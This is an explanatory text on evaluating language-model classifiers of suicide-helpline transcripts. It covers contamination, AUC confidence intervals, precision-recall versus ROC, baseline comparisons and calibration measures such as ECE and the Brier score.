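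None of this helps if the pool differs from future calls. To estimate how a model will perform on later calls at the same service, researchers train on earlier transcripts and test on later ones. This keeps the most recent transcripts out of training. Researchers also can't control how many positives are in the test set, so the last 60 calls might contain 10 or 25. Ma and colleagues recommend testing on consecutive calls as they arrive, which would also include calls their sample excluded, such as those longer than ten minutes.

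Testing at another site checks whether the classifier transfers, but it's usually the hardest test to arrange. Embrace's helpline is the only suicide-prevention line in Lebanon, so another site would be in another country. The dialect and the operators' labelling practices may both differ there, and a drop in AUC could come from either. In the psychosis data, researchers could train on all sites but one, test on that one and rotate. This would be informative at the large sites and nearly useless at the smallest. The interval for Temple's sensitivity minus Melbourne's already runs from −0.85 to 0.22.

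### What the base model may have read already

Splitting the data controls only which transcripts are used in fine-tuning. The language model was already pretrained on a large part of the public internet, which may include the test material or the outcome, a problem called contamination. The helpline transcripts are almost certainly uncontaminated, because they never left the service before the study. Contamination is harder to rule out for interviews that many research groups have shared and quoted in publications, and for conversations with people whose later history is public.

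Fezzi's audit is a useful guide here, although it used registry entries instead of transcripts and the models were not fine-tuned. Fezzi gave four models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) the designs of 675 cancer trials that started after 2015, and asked each model for the probability that a trial would be completed. Of these trials, 166 had stopped early. For comparison, Fezzi used a gradient-boosted decision tree trained on 1,691 older trials, whose training data could not have included anything about the test trials.

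The audit first found leakage in the input. For a finished or stopped trial, the registry gives the number of patients who actually enrolled, and a stopped trial usually has fewer than planned. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone ranked the trials with an AUC of 0.755, while the planned number gave 0.455, no better than chance. Removing the enrolment field lowered the tree's AUC from 0.716 to 0.556. The language models' AUCs fell much less, by between 0.024 and 0.051.

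The models' scores drew on memory of the trials from training. Fezzi removed the title, enrolment and registry number from each record and asked the models to identify the trial. Claude returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%. Nobody can work out that number from a trial's design, so the models must have seen these trials in training. Asking a model whether it recognised a trial was uninformative, since every model said yes for at least 89% of them. When Fezzi supplied only the number and title and invited the models to use what they remembered, each model's AUC was within 0.016 of its AUC on the full design without enrolment.

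The usual defence against memorisation is to split the data by date, but the audit shows how this can fail. Fezzi grouped the trials by when the registry posted their results. Without enrolment, Claude's AUC was 0.915 for results posted by 2022, 0.887 for 2023–24 and 0.886 from 2025 on. The tree's AUC, with enrolment, fell from 0.789 to 0.550 over the same groups. A reader might conclude that newer trials are harder and that Claude isn't relying on memory.

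Neither conclusion holds. Every trial had reached its main measurement date before Claude's training data ended in June 2026, so Claude could have read about even the newest group, and the split by posting date did not rule out memorisation. Claude gave the exact number for 66% of that group. The tree's performance fell because low enrolment no longer indicated that a trial had stopped. In the oldest group, stopped trials had a median of 63 patients, against 311 for completed ones, but in the newest group stopped trials had more patients than completed ones.

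Fezzi then collected trials whose status in the registry became final only after a given date, and showed the models the last version of each record before the change. These are the AUCs without enrolment:

| Model | 675 original trials (166 stopped) | 136 trials final from December 2025 (35 stopped) | 43 of these, final from July 2026 (9 stopped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
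| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.634 |

GPT-5.5's training data end on 1 December 2025, too early to include the final status of any of the 136 trials. Claude's training data could include it for 93 of them, so its result of 0.722 may partly reflect outcomes seen in training. On trials whose final status could not have been in its training data, Claude's result is 0.824, with an interval from 0.688 to 0.935, but only nine of those trials were stopped.

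The fall from the first column to the second may be due to the loss of memorized information or to harder trials, and the date alone can't distinguish the two. The date also doesn't rule out that the training data included earlier news about the trials, since 27 of the 136 had reached their main measurement date before 2024. Fezzi tested for memory by comparing models with different training cutoffs. If memory explained Claude's advantage over GPT-5.5, the advantage should be largest on the 93 trials that only Claude's training data could have covered. It was 0.010 on those trials and 0.237 on the 43 that neither model's training data could have covered. This is decent evidence that memory doesn't explain the gap between the two models, though it rests on only nine stopped trials, and both models may still have memorized some information about the trials.

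Similar precautions for transcripts are to test on conversations that took place after the base model's training cutoff and to check whether the model can continue a test transcript word for word from its opening. If it can't, that is only weak evidence that the transcript is held out, because the model may have learned the outcome without being able to reproduce the text.

### What the guidelines ask for

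Medical researchers have three main documents on held-out data, two of which are reporting checklists. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers prediction models of any type. It defines evaluation data as having no participants in common with the data used to train, tune or choose a model. It recommends that researchers report the dates and the number of centres, explain how they divided the data, justify the sample size separately for development and evaluation, and describe how performance varies across clusters such as hospitals. It also recommends reporting the number of outcome events in each analysis and a confidence interval for each performance estimate.

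*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased. Assessors ask whether the researchers avoided testing on the training data, whether the sample size was reasonable, whether there is evidence that a split avoided leakage, and whether any resampling repeated every step of model development. Researchers who chose settings in effect need nested cross-validation to meet the last criterion. The tool separates internal validation, which splits or resamples the development data, from external validation, which uses data from participants who played no part in development. It doesn't require external validation, so a careful random split can pass.

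*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adds items needed to check for contamination: the model's version and last training date, and the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and evaluation. Abstracts should specify the data splits and say whether the evaluation data were held out during training and tuning. The guideline defines leakage as the use of test data in training or fine-tuning, which arguably doesn't cover a new transcript from a caller who also appears in the training data. The checklist includes the numbers of participants and events, but has no item on justifying the sample size.

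By these standards, the helpline study reports its split and its counts, but it doesn't justify its sample size or give a confidence interval for its AUC, and it cannot show that no caller appears in both the training and test data. Zhu and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, which has no item on repeated visits by the same person. A study can therefore complete that checklist without stating whether its confidence intervals treat 4,691 segments as independent observations.

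## AUC: how well the scores rank transcripts

The AUC is the fraction of pairs of one positive and one negative transcript in which the positive one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half a pair. The helpline's high-risk test has 18 positive and 42 negative calls, which make 18 × 42 = 756 pairs. Ma and colleagues report an AUC of 0.9259 for the fine-tuned English Llama, which means that 700 pairs were in the right order and 56 were not. AceGPT, their best model on the original Arabic, had an AUC of 0.9061, or 685 pairs. Before fine-tuning, AceGPT had an AUC of 0.5893, or 445.5 pairs. The half pair means that at least one positive call had exactly the same score as a negative one.

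AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, the share of negative transcripts that the classifier flags, at every possible threshold. As the threshold drops past the transcripts one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, each positive transcript moves the curve up a step and each negative one moves it a step to the right.

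Suppose five transcripts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the ones at 0.9 and 0.6 are positive. From the highest score to the lowest, the ROC curve steps up, right, up, right, right. These steps divide the plot into a grid of two rows and three columns, with one cell for each pair of a positive and a negative transcript. A cell lies under the curve exactly when its positive transcript scores higher than its negative one. This is true of five of the six cells, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

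The helpline's plot has 18 rows and 42 columns. Llama's yes/no answers flagged 16 positive calls and 6 negative ones, which gives a single point on the plot, 16 rows up and 6 columns across. With only those answers, every call would have one of two scores, and the AUC would be the average of sensitivity and specificity, 0.873. The token probabilities raise it to 0.926 because they also rank the calls within the flagged and unflagged groups.

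Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this link between area and pairs to radiologists. In their example, one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale, about a tenth of the pairs were tied, and the area was 0.893. The link holds however the scores are distributed, even when a model's scores bunch near 0 and 1.

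### The uncertainty from 60 calls

Hanley and McNeil also gave a formula for the standard error of an AUC. For an AUC of $A$ with $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative transcripts, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive outscores both of two random negatives. The formula includes these terms because pairs that share a call are not independent. For example, a call from a high-risk caller who speaks calmly about a plan appears in 42 pairs, and a low score for that call can put many of them out of order.

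Anyone with the scores can estimate $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ directly. Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error depends very little on the shape of the score distributions, and they suggested $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ for readers who know only the AUC. For the English Llama, $A^2$ is 0.8573, $Q_1$ is 0.8621 and $Q_2$ is 0.8903, so

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.0686 + 17 \times 0.0047 + 41 \times 0.0330}{756}} = 0.045$$

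The last term makes up 90% of the sum, and after division by 756 it depends almost entirely on the number of positive calls. Adding a million negative calls to the test would lower the standard error only to 0.043. Five-fold cross-validation, which scores all 297 calls, would lower it to roughly 0.020 if the AUC stayed the same.

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from 0.84 to 1.01. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the upper limit is impossible. The lower limit is also too high, because when the true AUC is close to 1, estimates from small samples have a long tail towards 0.5, which a symmetric interval can't represent.

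Hanley and McNeil's rule of thumb is to distrust a symmetric confidence interval for an AUC if a sample of independent pairs giving the same precision would have fewer than five pairs out of order. An AUC of 0.926 with a standard error of 0.045 is as precise as a proportion estimated from about 35 independent pairs, although the test has 756 pairs. About 2.6 of the 35 would be out of order, so by this rule a symmetric interval is suspect here.

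The interval is better calculated on the logit scale, which has no upper or lower limit. The logit of 0.9259 is ln(0.9259/0.0741) = 2.526. Dividing the standard error by $A(1-A)$ converts it to this scale and gives 0.650. *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* uses this conversion to pool AUCs from heart-valve studies. The interval runs from 1.252 to 3.799 on the logit scale, which converts back to an AUC of 0.78 to 0.98. The same method gives the Arabic AceGPT an interval of 0.75 to 0.97.

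*A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) tested such intervals on simulated data. With 40 subjects and a true AUC of 0.9, three intervals computed without the logit step contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. The logit interval contained it about 95% of the time, even with twice as many negatives as positives, which is close to the helpline's mix.

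The other good option is the bootstrap, in which researchers resample the positive and negative calls separately and take the middle 95% of the resulting AUCs. The interval cannot extend above 1, and it uses the actual scores instead of an approximation for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, which may matter in a test this small. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the Hanley–McNeil standard error with one computed from the full scores on 40 datasets. The two agreed closely, with the largest differences on the datasets with 8 and 16 positives. Free software such as *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) computes intervals from the scores, so Ma and colleagues could add one without rerunning any model.

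A test with many more positives gives a much narrower interval. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.91 for ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The interval was 0.89 to 0.93 in a test of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

All of these intervals measure only how much the AUC could vary with the choice of test calls. They don't account for randomness in training or for picking the best of several models on the same test. Llama's 0.926 was the highest high-risk AUC among ten combinations of model and language, so it is probably somewhat too high.

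### Comparing two models on the same calls

Llama's AUC is 0.020 higher than AceGPT's. To find out whether a gap like this could be chance, researchers usually use DeLong's test, which *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes. The test divides the difference between the two AUCs by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. The difficulty is the standard error, because both models scored the same calls. A call that is hard for one model is probably hard for the other, so their AUCs tend to be too high or too low together, and the difference varies less than it would with separate calls:

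$$\text{Var}(A_1 - A_2) = \text{Var}(A_1) + \text{Var}(A_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A_1, A_2)$$

DeLong's method estimates the two variances and the covariance from the scores. For each model, it computes the share of negative calls that each positive call outscores and the share of positive calls that outscore each negative call. It estimates the variances from how much these shares vary from call to call, and the covariance from how closely the two models' shares vary together.

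The test requires the 60 scores from each model, but the published AUCs are enough to guess the result. If the errors in the two AUCs were uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.067. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 0.047. The 0.020 gap would be significant at the 5% level only if the correlation were above 0.98. The gap amounts to 15 pairs of one positive and one negative call, so it would disappear if a single positive call fell below 15 more negative calls in Llama's ranking.

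Hanley and McNeil calculated that a study needs 960 positive and 960 negative cases per model to have an 80% chance of telling a true AUC of 0.90 from one of 0.925, if each model is tested on separate cases. Testing both models on the same cases reduces the number, sometimes by a lot, but is very unlikely to reduce it to 18 positives.

Ma and colleagues are therefore right to call their rankings descriptive and to run no significance tests. They are less cautious in concluding that severe risk is easier to separate than milder suicidal thoughts. Llama's AUC was 0.926 on the high-risk task and 0.872 on the at-risk task. The at-risk test has only 39 positive and 36 negative calls, so its AUC has a standard error of 0.041. If the two tests were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.06, slightly more than the 0.054 gap itself. The AUC was higher on the high-risk task for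 eight of the ten combinations of model and language, but these results aren't independent because all ten combinations were tested on the same few calls.

### What does not change an AUC

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves it the same. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this by dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10% to choose more extensive surgery. After the division, no woman's probability exceeds 1%, so no one would be selected for that surgery, but the AUC would still be 0.91. Similarly, lowering every "yes" logit of a language model by 3 turns a score of 0.269 into 0.018 but doesn't change the ranking. Calibration measures whether the scores are accurate as probabilities.

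For the same reason, the AUC contains no information about the threshold. In the helpline study, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights had an AUC of 0.877 on the high-risk task after fine-tuning on the Arabic calls and 0.819 after fine-tuning on the English translations. Using their own yes/no answers, the Arabic version found 8 of the 18 high-risk calls (44%) and the English version found 13 (72%). The reported F1 scores imply 3 false alarms for the Arabic version and 10 for the English one. A helpline that chose the model with the higher AUC and used its yes/no answers would have missed 10 of these high-risk calls instead of 5.

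The Arabic version could find more callers with a lower threshold, but it is unclear how many false alarms it would then raise. Finding 13 of the 18 could mean anywhere from 3 to 13 false alarms, depending on how it ranked the remaining calls. The English version had 10. A plot with a dot for each call's score, in separate columns for positive and negative calls, would show the number. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this kind of plot alongside the AUC.

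Two models with the same AUC can be good at different parts of the ranking. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated one classifier that put many positives at the very top and another that did better lower down. The classifiers had the same full AUC but different areas up to a false positive rate of 0.1. Richardson and colleagues recommend this partial AUC when only the highest-scoring cases matter, for example when a supervisor has time for only a few calls a day. In the helpline test, the partial AUC would depend on the four highest-scoring negative calls, so it would be very noisy. Van Calster and colleagues reject partial AUCs on principle, because the tolerable false positive rate depends on the prevalence and on how serious each kind of error is.

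Changing the prevalence does not change the AUC either. The ROC curve stays the same if there are ten times as many negatives of the same kind. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows a model whose AUC is 0.934 both when half of the cases are positive and when 5% are, while the precision of its flags falls from 94.4% to 47.2%.

AUC depends on which negative calls are in the test. Ma and colleagues kept only calls of five to ten minutes, partly to exclude wrong numbers, silent calls and hang-ups. If they had added 42 such calls as negatives, and Llama had ranked them all below every positive call, the positive call would score higher in 1,456 of 1,512 positive-negative pairs. The AUC would rise from 0.926 to 0.963 although the model had not improved. AUCs from two services are comparable only if their negative calls are about equally hard to tell from the positive ones.

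A more basic problem with accuracy, the share of transcripts classified correctly, is that a model can score well by flagging nobody. Since 42 of the 60 test calls are negative, such a model is 70% accurate. The untuned AceGPT flagged nobody, as did the smallest language model after three training passes on the Arabic calls. The untuned Llama found 11 of the 18 high-risk calls but was only 78% accurate. If 5% of calls were high risk, a model that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate.

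Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the positive and negative classes, doesn't reliably show when a model gives every caller the same label. It was 0.41 for the models that flagged nobody on the high-risk task and 0.34 for an Arabic model that flagged every caller on the at-risk task. Van Calster and colleagues call accuracy and F1 improper measures at most thresholds that doctors would use, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can score higher on average than one with the correct probabilities.

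### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (sensitivity) at every threshold. Researchers usually summarise it by the average precision, which is the mean of the precision values recorded at each positive transcript going down the ranked list. This is often called PR-AUC or AUPRC. A random ranking has an ordinary AUC of about 0.5 at any prevalence, but its average precision is roughly equal to the prevalence.

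Average precision is hard to compare between datasets because it depends on the share of positive cases. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) describes a classifier with an AUC of 0.866 on two test sets. Its average precision is 0.884 when half the cases are positive and 0.354 when 1% are. In the helpline study, Llama has a higher AUC on the high-risk task than on the at-risk task (0.926 against 0.872) but a lower average precision (0.808 against 0.899), mostly because 30% of calls are positive on the high-risk task and 52% on the at-risk task.

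Many machine-learning researchers nevertheless prefer average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve, when positives are rare. The well-known paper *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues that ROC plots mislead people who misread specificity. If only one call in a hundred is positive, a classifier with 95% specificity will produce about five false flags for every true one, even if it catches every positive.

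The objection is about what readers infer from a ROC plot, but later authors often turned it into a claim that AUC is inflated when outcomes are rare. Richardson and colleagues tested that claim on simulated datasets of 10,000 cases, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. Each classifier's AUC stayed the same, apart from random variation, while its average precision changed drastically. Average precision still depended on prevalence after they subtracted the prevalence from it or divided it by the prevalence.

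McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* how AUC and average precision weight false positives differently. AUC is 1 minus the average false positive rate when each positive transcript's score is used in turn as the threshold. For average precision, each of these rates is first divided by the share of all transcripts that score above the threshold. The average is then multiplied by the share of negatives and subtracted from 1. Few transcripts score above a very high threshold, so a false positive near the top of the list lowers average precision much more than one further down.

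For example, suppose six transcripts, ranked from highest to lowest score, have the labels no, yes, yes, no, yes, no. In two places a negative transcript is directly above a positive one, and a developer could fix either error by swapping that pair.

| Ranking | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| After swapping the top two | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| After swapping the fourth and fifth | 0.67 | 0.64 |

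Either swap puts one more pair in order and adds the same amount to the AUC, but the swap at the top adds more than three times as much to the average precision as the other does. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between the measures depends on which errors do the most harm, and that the rarity of positives doesn't decide it. They recommend AUC for screening in which a missed case is the worst outcome, because the positives a classifier misses are the ones with low scores. They recommend average precision when each false positive is expensive, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for costly tests.

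Ma and colleagues consider a missed caller much worse than an unnecessary review, which by this reasoning favours AUC, but they also recommend reporting average precision. In their study, fine-tuning raised Llama's AUC on the high-risk task from 0.855 to 0.926 but its average precision only from 0.788 to 0.808. The improvement was therefore mostly among high-risk calls that had ranked low. This is consistent with the tuned model finding five more high-risk calls without more false alarms.

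The paper also misreads the results of an Arabic text classifier, which had an AUC of 0.751 and an average precision of 0.472. It describes the classifier as ranking calls acceptably but deciding poorly. Both numbers depend only on the ranking, not on the model's decisions. The gap between them means that some negative calls had very high scores.

McDermott and colleagues also warn that choosing models by average precision can favour groups with higher prevalence. In their simulations, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, and choosing by average precision improved the ranking mostly within the first group, sometimes at the expense of the second. Their results on real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence and clearer where prevalence differed. If a helpline's high-risk calls came mostly from one age group, choosing a model this way could favour callers of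 that age.

Researchers still disagree about whether average precision is better than AUC for rare outcomes. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed it was, 167 of them without a citation. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling AUC misleading and object that average precision ignores true negatives. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* calls average precision essential. Its models had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74 for a tumour marker found in about 21% of slides, but their average precision was only 0.41 to 0.45, and they detected only 7% to 8% of the positive slides at the default threshold. Average precision does give a less favourable picture of those models, but the poor detection is a problem with the default threshold, which neither metric evaluates.

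*Resolving Power* compares how well each measure distinguishes models of similar quality, given its sampling error. It finds that AUC is usually better, but average precision is better when the models are already good. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers software for detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, concludes from McDermott and colleagues' work that neither measure is always preferable. A report can easily include both, provided it gives the prevalence next to the average precision.

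### What to compare an AUC with

Van Calster and colleagues point out that there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful. An AUC of 0.926 is easier to judge next to what cheaper methods achieve on the same transcripts. These are results from the helpline's 60 high-risk test calls:

| Model | Language | Pairs in order (of 756) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | English | 700 | 0.926 |
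| AceGPT 70B, fine-tuned | Arabic | 685 | 0.906 |
| Llama 70B, untuned | English | 646 | 0.855 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | English | 628 | 0.831 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned | English | 619 | 0.819 |
| CAMeLBERT, fine-tuned | Arabic | 583 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned | Arabic | 502 | 0.664 |
| AceGPT 70B, untuned | Arabic | 445.5 | 0.589 |

Fine-tuning raised AceGPT's AUC by 0.317 over the untuned model, more than three times the standard error of the gain even if the errors of the two AUCs are treated as uncorrelated. Llama's AUC rose by 0.071, which would be statistically significant only if those errors had a correlation of about 0.8 or more. The English-language result is therefore weaker evidence that 237 labelled calls were worth collecting.

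BERT-large and CAMeLBERT are encoders, older and much smaller models that classify text but don't write it. They can read only 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers split each transcript into overlapping pieces. The best large model beat the best encoder on both tasks and in both languages. But on the English calls, BERT-large, with 340 million weights, did slightly better than Qwen with 14 billion, and on the Arabic calls the smallest Qwen did clearly worse than CAMeLBERT. Encoders this small can run on a single ordinary graphics card, which would suit a service that must keep its recordings on site.

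Ma and colleagues did not test a word-count model, which fits a simple classifier to how often each word appears in a transcript. They cite the study of SafeUT text chats, in which a neural network missed fewer at-risk clients than a word-count model did. A word-count model would be a particularly useful check on the helpline calls because, if the operators' questions and the callers' answers contain the assessment, counting words like "plan" and "pills" might be enough to reach an AUC near 0.9.

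On data other than transcripts, conventional methods sometimes have much higher AUCs than language models. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with gradient-boosted decision trees on hospital records. In predicting whether a patient would go home within 24 hours, the trees had an AUC of 0.847 and GPT-4 had 0.629. In predicting whether an emergency patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours, the trees had 0.894 and GPT-4 had 0.602. Adding five similar patients to the prompt as examples raised GPT-4's AUCs only to 0.638 and 0.610.

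The comparison favored the trees, which had learned from the hospitals' own data, while GPT-4 had no fine-tuning. The inputs were also numbers and categories, such as vital signs and counts of earlier visits, where a language model's knowledge of language helps little. The reported intervals also seem too narrow. GPT-4's AUC of 0.629 has a reported interval of 0.625 to 0.634, but with 1,500 test patients the Hanley–McNeil standard error is at least about 0.014, which makes the interval about six times as wide. Brown and colleagues drew 30 bootstrap samples and seem to have computed an interval for the average of those samples. The gap of more than 0.2 is too large for wider intervals to change the conclusion.

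With very few labels, however, language models can outperform conventional methods. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) put 10, 20 or 50 labelled patients into the prompts of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 and compared them with five conventional methods trained on the same patients. The tasks were predicting death from sepsis, the spread of gastric cancer to the lymph nodes, and a subtype of leukaemia, with 400 test patients each. With fewer than 50 training patients, the language models did better on average, with AUCs between 0.78 and 0.94 from as few as ten. The advantage depended on telling the models what the numbers meant, which suggests that it came from medical knowledge they already had.

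The helpline's 237 training calls are above the range where Bigan and Dufour found an advantage and far below the size of the hospital datasets. Neither study used conversations, so we can't predict from them whether a conventional method would match Llama on the calls, but they are a reason to test one, which takes minutes.

A helpline's managers would care most about how the model compares with people, but that is the hardest comparison to make. The operators can't be used because their entries are the labels. A second counsellor would have to rate the same 60 redacted transcripts without seeing those entries. Yes/no ratings would give one point on the ROC plot, so the fair comparison is whether that point lies above or below the model's curve. If the counsellor found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls with 3 false alarms, they would beat Llama's yes/no answers, which had 6 false alarms. But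 with so few calls, this difference could easily be chance.

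## Calibration: whether a score matches observed frequency

If a model is calibrated, about 90% of the calls it scores 0.90 have a positive label. A supervisor will probably read a score of 0.90 as a 90% chance that the call is high risk, which is correct only if the model is calibrated. A good AUC doesn't guarantee calibration.

Suppose a service has 1,000 transcripts, 100 of them positive, and a model that gives only two scores:

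| Score | Transcripts | Positive | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| 0.02 | 850 | 40 | 4.7% |

Of the 90,000 pairs of a positive and a negative transcript, 48,600 are in the right order and 37,800 are ties, so the AUC is 0.75. If the model gave scores of 0.40 and 0.047 instead, the AUC would still be 0.75, but the scores would match the observed frequencies.

The harm from wrong scores depends on the threshold. A supervisor who reviews every call with at least a 10% chance of being high risk would review the same 150 calls with either pair of scores. A service that interrupts a call only when the chance is above 50% would interrupt 150 calls with the original scores, 90 of them wrongly, and none with the corrected scores. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove more generally that people can treat calibrated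 scores as true probabilities when making decisions, and no other rule based on the same scores would serve them better on average, however they weigh different mistakes.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a study of 2 million patients, QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham had 0.776. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

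### Four grades of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. The weakest, mean calibration, requires the average score to equal the prevalence. In the example, the average score is 0.152 and the prevalence is 0.10, so the model predicts 152 positives per 1,000 transcripts where there are 100. Researchers often report the ratio of observed to expected positives, which is 0.66 here.

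Scores can match the observed frequency on average and still be far from it at each score. Lowering both logits by 1.61 turns the scores into 0.64 and 0.004, which average 0.10. The observed frequencies are still 40% for the first score and 4.7% for the second.

Weak calibration also requires the scores to have the right spread. Researchers check this by fitting a logistic regression of the labels on the logit of the score:

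$$\text{logit}(\text{observed frequency}) = a + b \times \text{logit}(\text{score})$$

If they fix $b$ at 1 and fit only $a$, they get the calibration intercept. It is −1.61 in the example, and a negative value means the scores are too high on average. If they fit both numbers, $b$ is the calibration slope. On the logit scale, the two scores in the example are 6.09 apart and the two observed frequencies are 2.60 apart, so the slope is 0.43. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, which is the usual result of overfitting. A slope above 1 means the scores are too moderate.

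ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had a slope of 0.93 and an intercept of 0.81 in the test that Van Calster and colleagues analysed. The spread of its probabilities was about right, but they were too low, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. When Austrian researchers tested a model for coronary artery disease in Innsbruck, both the spread and the overall level of its probabilities were wrong, with a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04.

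Moderate calibration requires every score to match the observed frequency among the transcripts given that score. The example has only two scores, and a straight line can always pass through two points, so weak and moderate calibration are the same there. With many scores, a model can have a perfect intercept and slope and still give scores that are too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends.

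Strong calibration requires the scores to match observed frequencies for every combination of input values. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, say that this happens "only in utopia". Nobody could check it for transcripts, because the model uses the whole text and each conversation is different, so every combination occurs only once.

### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

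A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, has the score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The example has a point far below the diagonal, at (0.90, 0.40), and one slightly above it, at (0.02, 0.047).

Most models give nearly every transcript a different score, so researchers either fit a smooth curve to the labels or sort the transcripts into groups called bins. Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises the binned version in one number. It is the average gap between score and frequency, weighted by the size of the bins:

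$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ transcripts fall in bin $b$, $\bar{s}_b$ is their average score and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that are positive. In the example the ECE is 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.027 = 0.098, so the scores are wrong by about ten percentage points on average. Unlike the diagram, the ECE doesn't show the direction of the errors.

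The ECE depends on the bins. If all 1,000 transcripts went into one bin, it would fall to 0.052, because some of the overestimation at high scores would cancel the underestimation at low scores. Gopalan and Hu describe a more extreme case. Suppose half of the transcripts are positive and the model scores every transcript 0.5, so its ECE is zero. If the scores then change to 0.501 for the positive transcripts and 0.499 for the negative ones, the ECE without bins jumps to 0.499, because each score now goes with only one label. It is also 0.499 with ten equal-width bins, since a bin boundary separates the two scores, but zero with nine, since both scores fall in the same bin. Gopalan and Hu prefer measures that change only slightly when the scores change slightly, such as smooth calibration error.

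The ECE has another weakness that no choice of bins can fix. If 10% of transcripts are positive, a model that gives every transcript 0.10 has an ECE of zero, although it doesn't distinguish between any two callers. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same objection to comparing models by ECE.

### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score and log loss don't have this weakness, because they compare each score with its transcript's label. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the label, where the label is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Log loss is the cross-entropy loss used in fine-tuning, computed from the score and averaged over the transcripts. Lower is better for both.

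| Scores | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.386 |
| 0.10 for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.40 and 0.047 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.262 |

By both Brier score and log loss, the original model does worse than scoring every transcript at the prevalence, and the model with corrected scores does better. Log loss penalizes confident errors more than the Brier score does. A positive transcript with a score of 0.02 adds 0.96 to the Brier sum and 3.91 to the log loss sum, and a score of exactly 0 would make the log loss infinite.

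Both are proper scoring rules, which means that no scores have a lower expected loss than the true probabilities. Suppose 40% of the transcripts in a group are positive and a model scores the whole group $s$. The expected Brier score is

$$0.4(1-s)^2 + 0.6s^2 = (s-0.4)^2 + 0.24$$

This is lowest at $s = 0.4$. The average absolute difference between score and label is not a proper scoring rule. In the example, it is lower for a model that gives everyone a score of zero (0.100) than for the calibrated scores (0.148).

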